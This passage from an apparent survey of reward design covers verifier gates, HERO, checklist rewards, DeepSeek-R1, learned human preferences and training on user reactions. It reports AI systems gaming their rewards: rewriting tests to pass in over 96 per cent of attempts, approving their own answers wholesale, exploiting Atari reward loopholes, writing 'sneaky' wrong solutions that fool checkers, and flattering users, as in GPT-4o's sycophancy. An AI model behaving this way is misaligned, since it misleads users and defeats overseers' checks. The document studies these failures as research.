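A *gate* gives every failing attempt a reward of zero and uses the reward model's score only for attempts that pass. The wrong answer in the example gets 0 and the correct one gets 3. FrontierCode's blocking criteria work this way. In the tax example, patches A and B both pass, so the developer's preference decides between them, while a patch that charges the wrong tax gets zero even if its code is elegant. The designer has to keep the scores above zero, or a passing patch with a score of -2 would rank below a failing one.

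A gate is useful only if the verifier correctly identifies good work. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems. They chose many of these because the correct answer can take a complicated form. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, and *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Checker | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
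|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1 | 97.5 |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5 | 89.3 |
| Reward model, accepting scores of at least 1 | 91.7 | 67.7 |
| Reward model, accepting scores of at least 7 | 62.4 | 78.5 |

The strictest checker rejected nine out of ten correct answers, sometimes because of punctuation. Another rule-based checker had trouble when an answer listed the right items in a different order. A gate built on a checker this strict would discard the reward model's scores for most correct answers. At the lower threshold, the reward model rejected few correct answers but accepted 46 per cent of the wrong ones. It would make a poor gate, though it could still help to rank answers that have already received the same verdict.

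### When every attempt gets the same verdict

Gates and pass-or-fail rewards share another weakness. In group-relative training, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem, the usual formula is

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, where three of the assistant's eight attempts passed, the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failing one about -0.77. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the assistant learns nothing from them, even if one attempt was one line away from working and another deleted half the project.

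HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues developed, uses reward-model scores to separate such attempts without letting a failing attempt overtake a passing one. It first sorts the attempts by the verifier's verdict. It then finds each attempt's relative position among those with the same verdict:

position = (score - lowest score) / (highest score - lowest score + ε)

The lowest-scoring attempt has position 0 and the highest has position 1, or very nearly, because ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

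failing attempt: -α + 2α × position

passing attempt: (1 - β) + 2β × position

With α = β = 0.1, failing attempts get a reward between -0.1 and 0.1, and passing attempts get one between 0.9 and 1.1. The table applies all three rules to the earlier pair of answers and two more.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Weighted sum | Gate | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Correct | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
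| Wrong | 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.1 |

HERO ignores how far apart the scores are. If the two correct answers had scored 3 and 3.01, they would still have earned almost exactly 0.9 and 1.1, even though the reward model rated them almost equally. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer can earn at most 0.1, so HERO cannot fully undo the error.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Suppose all eight attempts fail and HERO gives four of them -0.1 and the other four 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are -1 and 1. A group with four passes and four failures would also get advantages of -1 and 1, so the reward model's preference between wrong answers would affect training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the division because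 of this kind of distortion. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.1 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Dividing the weighted rewards by their standard deviation would cancel the weight, so it can only have an effect if training skips that division or applies the weight afterwards. Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 per cent on problems whose answers are easy to check, and from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent on one set of problems whose answers are harder to check.

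### How well HERO worked

Tao and colleagues trained two small language models, each on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. They tested the models on about 1,000 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the correct one. The figures are average accuracies over two sets of these problems.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
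|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, and its largest lead was 9.2 points over the verifier in the first row. Each model answered each test problem once, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The smaller gain from hard-to-check training problems is surprising, because the reward model should help most there. This may be because the researchers chose problems where a generated solution had failed the checker. Some of those solutions may have been wrong, in which case the problems were hard to solve but not hard to check.

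The researchers also tried weighted sums of the verifier's and the reward model's scores, giving the verifier a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On one of the two hard-to-check test sets, adding the reward model's scores this way brought practically no benefit. The sums reached between 60.2 and 61.4 per cent, compared with 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO.

The reward model's scores were most useful for ranking failed attempts. Adding them only to those attempts raised accuracy on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent. A reward model ten times larger did no better on these problems, which suggests that the improvement came from how HERO combines the signals.

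HERO's reward model scores mathematics, so these experiments test the combining rule and show little about human taste. A reward model for taste would matter most among attempts that pass, like patches A and B, whereas HERO gained most from those that fail. If taste were used to rank failures, and people preferred the most confident of eight wrong answers, HERO would train the model to sound confident when it is wrong. Setting α to zero would avoid this by giving all failing attempts the same reward, but it would also remove the signal that helped most in mathematics.

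### Partial credit from a checklist

Some tasks have several requirements, and a single pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how many of them a response met. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one language model turn each prompt into a checklist and another judge each item separately. The reward is the share of items the response satisfies. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

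Averaging several judgments can cancel out some of the judge's mistakes, but partial credit also rewards incomplete work. Suppose a judge that gives one overall verdict wrongly approves 30 per cent of the responses that miss a requirement. The right reward for these responses is 0, so the average squared error is 0.30. Suppose another judge checks five items separately, getting each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Its average squared error is 0.09 for a response that meets only one item, but 0.57 for a response that meets four, because the checklist usually gives that response most of the points. The checklist therefore helps separate poor attempts from very poor ones, but it can be misleading about near misses. If the missing item is "customers pay the right tax", a gate on that item would solve the problem.

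Dash and colleagues found that checklist rewards raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points on instructions that a program can check, even though training used only the language model's judgments. When the model in training judged its own answers without safeguards, its accuracy fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps while its reward rose, because it learned to approve almost everything. The researchers reduced this effect by also training the model on labelled examples of correct judgments and penalising it for approving too much.

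### Separating the signals by prompt and stage

Another solution is to apply the two signals to different answers. The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes a version called R1-Zero, which learned only from automatic rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But the reward did not take readability into account, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions.

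For R1 itself, the developers began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The developers then used reinforcement learning, adding the share of words in the right language to the reward for correctness. The share cannot exceed 1, so a correct answer in mixed languages still earns at least as much as a wrong answer in one language, if both have the right format. In a test on a smaller model, DeepSeek (2025) found that language mixing got steadily worse without the language reward and stayed under control with it. Adding the reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse.

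After another round of training on examples, the developers ran a final stage of reinforcement learning with both kinds of signal. Answers to prompts in mathematics, coding and logic earned rule-based rewards, and answers to general prompts earned scores from reward models for helpfulness or safety. The helpfulness model didn't score mathematics answers, so a pleasant style could not make up for a wrong one. But two correct programs still earned the same reward, even if their quality differed greatly.

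This final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps reported by DeepSeek, the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming contest problems fell. The developers also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking.

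The scores at each stage show the effect of this order. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers to general requests, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 after readable examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
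| After more examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Final R1, after training with both signals | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

Training on readable examples improved answers to general requests but lowered the mathematics score to 19 points below R1-Zero's. The next stages recovered the loss. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7, and slightly improved mathematics and coding. The table cannot show how much of these gains came from the last 400 steps, because the earlier steps of that stage also changed the model.

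These gains are also weaker evidence of what people prefer than they seem, because an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in each of the 66,000 pairs that trained the helpfulness model. The developers had it judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear preference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones. But the instructions they gave DeepSeek-V3 followed the format of the Arena-Hard benchmark, so part of R1's higher Arena-Hard score may come from learning to write answers that this kind of automatic judge rates highly.

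### Several rewards for the same patch

A coding assistant should get both signals on the same prompt, because a developer wants correct code and good style in the same patch. For Composer 2, Cursor based the main reward on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. It added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

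Cursor watched the model for new habits during training and added some of these rewards when it found a problem. At one point the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Designers use the same cycle of watching and editing to repair a faulty reward, but Cursor did it during the training run.

Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, which users experience as waiting time and cost:

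penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 - q) - 1) / (k(1 - q))

Here x is the model's effort, a weighted total of the text it writes, the output it reads from tools, its tool calls and its turns, while k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for an effort of 3, 4 points for 8 and 6 points for 15. The first 3 units of effort add as much to the penalty as the 7 units between 8 and 15. This pushes the model to finish easy tasks quickly but leaves it room to work longer on hard ones. Cursor reports that the model learned to save effort by, for example, making several tool calls at once.

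The total includes the text of tool calls and final messages as well as the model's reasoning. If the penalty counted only the reasoning, the model could reduce the penalty by reasoning in code comments instead.

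## What do systems learn from both signals that one alone does not teach?

To find out what a second signal adds, researchers train the same model twice, once with success as the only reward and once with both signals, and compare the results. In most of these experiments, another model gives the feedback during training instead of a person, because it is cheaper. Researchers then need a separate test to find out whether real people notice a difference.

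### Learning when to ask a question

A developer may report a tax bug as "checkout total is wrong" without saying which orders it affects. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to handle such requests. A language model shortened real bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent, based on the open model Seed-OSS-36B, had to name the functions that needed changing. It could question a simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, that had access to the full report. Each simulated user also had a preference about questions, such as answering only multiple-choice questions or wanting no questions at all. The researchers used 12 preferences in training and kept 8 for testing.

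The reward adds three parts:

reward = task success + interaction + preference

For the interaction part, the simulated user sorts each question by how much effort it takes to answer. A question is low-effort if the full report contains the answer, medium-effort if the user has to think and then reply "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. For the preference part, it gains 0.05 for following the user's preference completely. If it violates the preference, it loses 0.1 for each long-winded question to a user who wants short ones, 0.5 for each open question to a user who answers only multiple choice, and 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions.

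Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finding the right functions, and its user answers only multiple-choice questions. The agent has asked one multiple-choice question that the report answers and one open question that the report doesn't answer. The interaction part is -0.1 and the preference part is -0.5, so the total is 0.4. Without the open question, the total would have been 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.1. Training limits every total to the range from 0 to 1, so this becomes 1 and the bonuses make no difference to a fully successful attempt. With a user who wants no questions, a correct answer after one easy question earns only 1 + 0.05 - 1 = 0.05.

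The table gives the results on 488 vague bug reports. The task score (F1) reflects both how many of the right functions the agent named and how many wrong ones it added. The interaction score is the percentage of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session fails this test if the agent asks a question that takes more effort to answer, or gets the task wrong without asking anything. The preference score is the percentage of sessions that followed the user's preference, among those with at least one question.

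| Rewards used in training | Task | Interaction | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Success and interaction | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on success alone raised the task score by 18.2 points but lowered the preference score by 11.6. Training with all three rewards raised the task score by 17.7 points, the interaction score by 31.9 and the preference score by 20.2. Nearly all of the task gain therefore came from the success reward, while the other two changed how the agent treated the user. They did not teach the agent to be considerate in general, since the agent that learned to spare users effort followed their preferences less often than the one trained only on success. On a second task, answering difficult research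 questions with a search tool, success-only training also lowered the preference score, from 64.8 to 48.2, while training with all three rewards raised it to 76.9.

The agent also learned to tell vague requests from complete ones. Before training, it asked at least one question in about half of the sessions with a vague bug report. After training, it did so in all of them, but it still rarely asked when the report was complete. The average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2. Medium-effort questions became more common early in training and then declined. Without the interaction reward, they kept increasing as the agent left more of its work to the user.

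In a preliminary comparison, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session without penalties or bonuses, and only 51 per cent of them were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 90 per cent were good. Adding the bonuses raised the number to 1.10, with 93 per cent good. The penalties taught the agent to hold back pointless questions, and the bonuses kept it from becoming too reluctant to ask.

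The agent also got better at following the eight preferences it had not seen in training, such as a request to put every question in JSON, a data format. The starting model already complied with this request nearly 100 per cent of the time, but compliance fell to about 30 per cent over the course of training without the preference reward.

### How programmers rated the agent

Simulated users supplied all the feedback in training, so Sun and colleagues also ran a study with 33 people who had programming experience. Together, the participants worked on 100 bug reports with each of three agents: the one trained on all three rewards, its starting model, and GPT-5. That made 300 sessions, or about nine per person. Participants did not know which agent they had. They started with a short message, answered the agent's questions, could ask for changes, and filled in a questionnaire at the end.

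The trained agent received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for its starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It nearly matched GPT-5's rating although it resolved only 71 per cent of the problems, compared with GPT-5's 85. The starting model resolved 70 per cent, so better bug fixing is unlikely to explain why the trained agent was rated higher. The trained agent asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the other two agents. Participants considered the number of questions about right in 79 per cent of its sessions, and said it followed their preferences in 67.7 per cent, more than for either of the others.

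The agent performed worse with people than the simulation had suggested. It asked almost no high-effort questions in training, but with real users it asked more of them than the other agents did. Some participants complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, and said it went in circles when they could not supply a detail. The agent's questions were probably also easier to answer in the study than they would be in practice, because participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix. No participant used the agent trained only on success, so the study cannot separate the effect of the user-related rewards from that of the extra training.

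### Fixing a bug the way a programmer would

Sun and colleagues had to write a scoring rule for every preference. Examples of human work can convey habits that nobody has listed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined such examples with a verifier. Their method, VARL, trains a second network called a *discriminator* to tell human outputs from the model's. The reward is

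reward = pass × D

where pass is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. This is a gate, so a failing output earns nothing. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, and it sees only outputs that passed, so it cannot simply learn to recognise mistakes.

Suppose programmers fix 90 per cent of bugs with a small edit and 10 per cent by rewriting the program, while 20 per cent of the model's passing fixes are small edits and 80 per cent are rewrites. If human and model fixes are equally common in its training data, an ideal discriminator gives each kind of fix

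D = human share / (human share + model share)

The reward is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 for a small edit and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11 for a rewrite, so training favours small edits. If the model made only small edits, their reward would drop to 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, while the reward for an occasional rewrite would be almost 1. The two rewards are equal only when the model's mix of edits and rewrites matches the human mix. A fixed reward for small edits would have pushed the model to make only small edits.

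Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on faulty Python programs from programming contests, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. It raised the share of successful fixes from 50 to 65 per cent, and its edits were about as long as the human ones. A model trained only on the tests reached a similar success rate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Models trained only on the human fixes made small edits but did not become more accurate.

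A discriminator like this could tell patch A from patch B in the tax example, because it takes the code as input. It would score A higher if programmers usually delete a faulty line instead of compensating for it elsewhere. But it learns what people write, which may differ from what a maintainer would accept. The researchers measured style only by edit length and did not ask programmers to rate the fixes.

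The second task was writing stories. No program can verify a story, so a language model decided the "pass" by comparing each story with a human one and picking the better. When a different model judged the results, VARL's stories beat the human ones 22 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. Thirty per cent of those stories were overwritten, and more than half had an ominous tone, which only about 10 per cent of human stories had.

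In the third task, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution together with the test file, so it could cheat by changing the tests. Ordinary training on the test results led to cheating in more than 96 per cent of attempts, even with a penalty for moving away from a model that had imitated the examples. VARL cheated in about 1 per cent and raised the true success rate from 20 to 60 per cent. Once the model cheated often, the discriminator could use cheating to tell its outputs from the examples. That works only if cheating is rare in the examples. Here the examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and 10 per cent of them contained cheating.

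When the researchers added the two signals in this task instead of multiplying them, a cheating solution still earned a point for passing, and results were much worse. For bug fixing, the choice made little difference. The method also needs a fair number of examples, and training can be unstable. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length, and the model's stories kept growing and shrinking. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead solved most of the problem.

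### Solutions that people can check

A correct solution is less useful if nobody can tell that it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only the right final answer. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

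To fix this, the researchers trained the model to convince a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In a "helpful" role, the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that it rated that way. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, which made earlier tricks less effective. The contractors took no part in the training, but they judged the helpful solutions from later rounds more quickly and accurately, and by the end these were as easy to check as the starting model's. The sneaky solutions became harder for them to recognize as wrong.

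The checkable solutions were right less often, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at 20 percentage points, from 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness to 60 per cent. Kim and Lee avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the answer right, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time, and the pair 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's reached 22.3 per cent, which Kim and Lee suggest may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

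Another approach tests whether other models can follow a model's reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length and had three "listener" models finish it. The first model earned a reward whenever a listener reached the same answer it had, right or wrong. To test whether its explanations were honest, the researchers added a hint to some questions and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when it changed its answer. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for two models on four sets of questions.

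| Training | Correct answers | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +2.9 | -1.8 |
| Listeners' agreement only | -2.7 | +3.9 |
| Both rewards added together | -1.2 | -1.3 |
| Listeners' agreement, then correct answers | +1.6 | +2.5 |

Adding the rewards together left the models worse on both measures than they were before training. The last method worked better because it kept the signals apart. It used reinforcement learning for the listeners' agreement, then trained the model to give the right answer without directly changing its reasoning. A system trained with both signals therefore may not learn from both. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), legibility in current models is mostly a by-product of other training choices.

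### Robots that a person can take over

A robot learning to insert a plug can get an automatic reward when the plug is in, but it may need many attempts to get there, and each failure takes time and can damage something. According to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), robots with simple grippers can reach strong performance within hours, but the same approach takes far longer for a hand with many joints. Researchers therefore let a person take control before a mistake becomes serious.

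*PAKT* (2026) uses a typical set-up. A trained classifier scores the robot's observations for success and gives a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. A supervisor can hold down a button to pause the policy, then steer the robot with a hand controller or move its arm directly. The recorded correction serves both as a demonstration and as experience for reinforcement learning. Imitating corrections alone would limit the robot to its supervisor's skill. *OHP-RL* (2026) gives this as the main reason for adding reinforcement learning, which lets the robot improve beyond the corrections.

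Human help is expensive, so recent work tries to train robots better with less of it. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to notice when a robot is making no progress and return it to a more promising position. Compared with the best existing methods that use human corrections, it raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent and reduced human interventions by 57 per cent. The comparison shows that software can replace many of the corrections, but not how well the robots would have done without human help. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), measures the robot's growing independence by counting the steps under human control.

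Both signals can be wrong. A camera may not see whether a small part is in place, so in *HiL-ResRL* (2026) the operator decides whether an attempt succeeded. Human corrections vary in quality, particularly on humanoid robots, which are hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026) cites a finding that a badly matched takeover can make a robotic hand jump suddenly and perform worse afterwards. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a further problem caused by combining the signals. If a robot holds a plug at the wrong angle and a person rescues the attempt, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and training may also credit the steps that made the rescue necessary.

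*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compares automatic rewards with human judgment more directly, using a simulated house. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate people following each other's conversational instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters then watched recordings of the agent and marked when it got closer to its goal or further from it. A reward model trained on their 5.1 million marks provided the reward for further training.

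In live sessions, people judged 89 per cent of this agent's interactions successful, which was 93 per cent of the human success rate. Another version learned from programmed rewards for six kinds of task, such as counting objects or placing one next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly on requests people had made up. The agent trained on human judgments improved on both. Its advantage may come partly from more varied training, since six kinds of programmed task cover much less than thousands of free conversations.

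### What early Atari agents learned from people

Atari games allow a cleaner test because each game has a built-in score that researchers can hide from the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents made substantial progress in most of the seven games, though they often fell short of agents trained on the score.

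In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's score. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes a car, so the score gave it little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A different learning algorithm achieved similar results from the score alone, so the advantage came from faster guidance, not from information missing from the score. Similarly, raters judging clips of a simulated four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this helped the robot more than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

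Christiano and colleagues also used human comparisons to teach behaviours that the environment's score did not reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons between clips of play with recordings of an expert player. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Demonstrations got the agent past this stage. Agents that learned from both beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and they played Pong and Enduro better than people do. In most of these runs, a program simulated the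 human comparisons by preferring whichever clip scored more points.

Real people did better than this program only in the shooting game Beamrider, and they did clearly worse in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than scoring. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the agent then sometimes benefited from missing the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. The annotator also favoured clips in which the agent moved in a particular direction, to encourage exploration, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

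Even correct comparisons record only which clip was better, not by how much. This hurt the agent in the submarine game Seaquest, where bringing divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting enemies. The agent averaged 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's score.

The value of feedback also depended on when people gave it. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a finished reward model without further comparisons, the agent found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

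### Measured gains and their cost

The "more nuanced behaviour" in these experiments consists of specific habits that researchers can count. An agent asks one useful question instead of five mixed ones, or changes a few words of code instead of rewriting the program. A model writes fewer ominous stories, or a solution that a stranger can check in 45 seconds. Nearly all of these habits match something scored or demonstrated in the second signal, so the experiments give little reason to expect improvement in qualities left out of that signal.

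The effect on task performance ranged from almost nothing to a large loss. Sun and colleagues' two extra rewards lowered the software task score by only half a point, and models trained with VARL fixed about as many bugs as models trained on tests alone. The loss was largest in Kirchner's experiment, where the same text had to reach the right answer and convince a weak checker. Kim and Lee removed nearly all of that loss by giving the two jobs to different models.

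Sun and colleagues also tested their agent on writing complete patches, which it had not been trained to do. With vague bug reports, its success rate rose from 29 to about 36 per cent. With complete reports, where it had little need to ask questions, the rate fell from 55.8 to about 53.0 per cent, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance on 100 tasks.

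## What goes wrong when users' reactions become part of the reward?

A company with millions of users gets their reactions to its product at no extra cost, so it doesn't need to hire annotators. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have all trained models on such reactions and published accounts of the results. Each found that its model had learned something users didn't want.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1 per cent of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who left them tended to come back. Users had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week if the share of replies they gave hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, compared with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up ratings.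 These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and return.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Across live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show whether the predictions would stay reliable once it trained a version to do so.

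Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety, both based on expert annotators' comparisons. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
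| Change in hearts received | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but reward model scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size, since it predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring of two answers about 56 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 0.25 points.

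The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The hearts users left increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Removing such examples from the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

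People often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, although the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1. As future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, since a helpfulness model should give a goodbye a low score unless the user is leaving.

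### Thumbs at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

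The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a term to a weighted sum can reduce the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

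Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of its evaluations measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

Neither this account nor OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the weights of the rewards, identifies the primary signal or reports how much more sycophantic the model became. OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

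OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to consider blocking a release over faults in a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

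### Edits at Cursor

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, -0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

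0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

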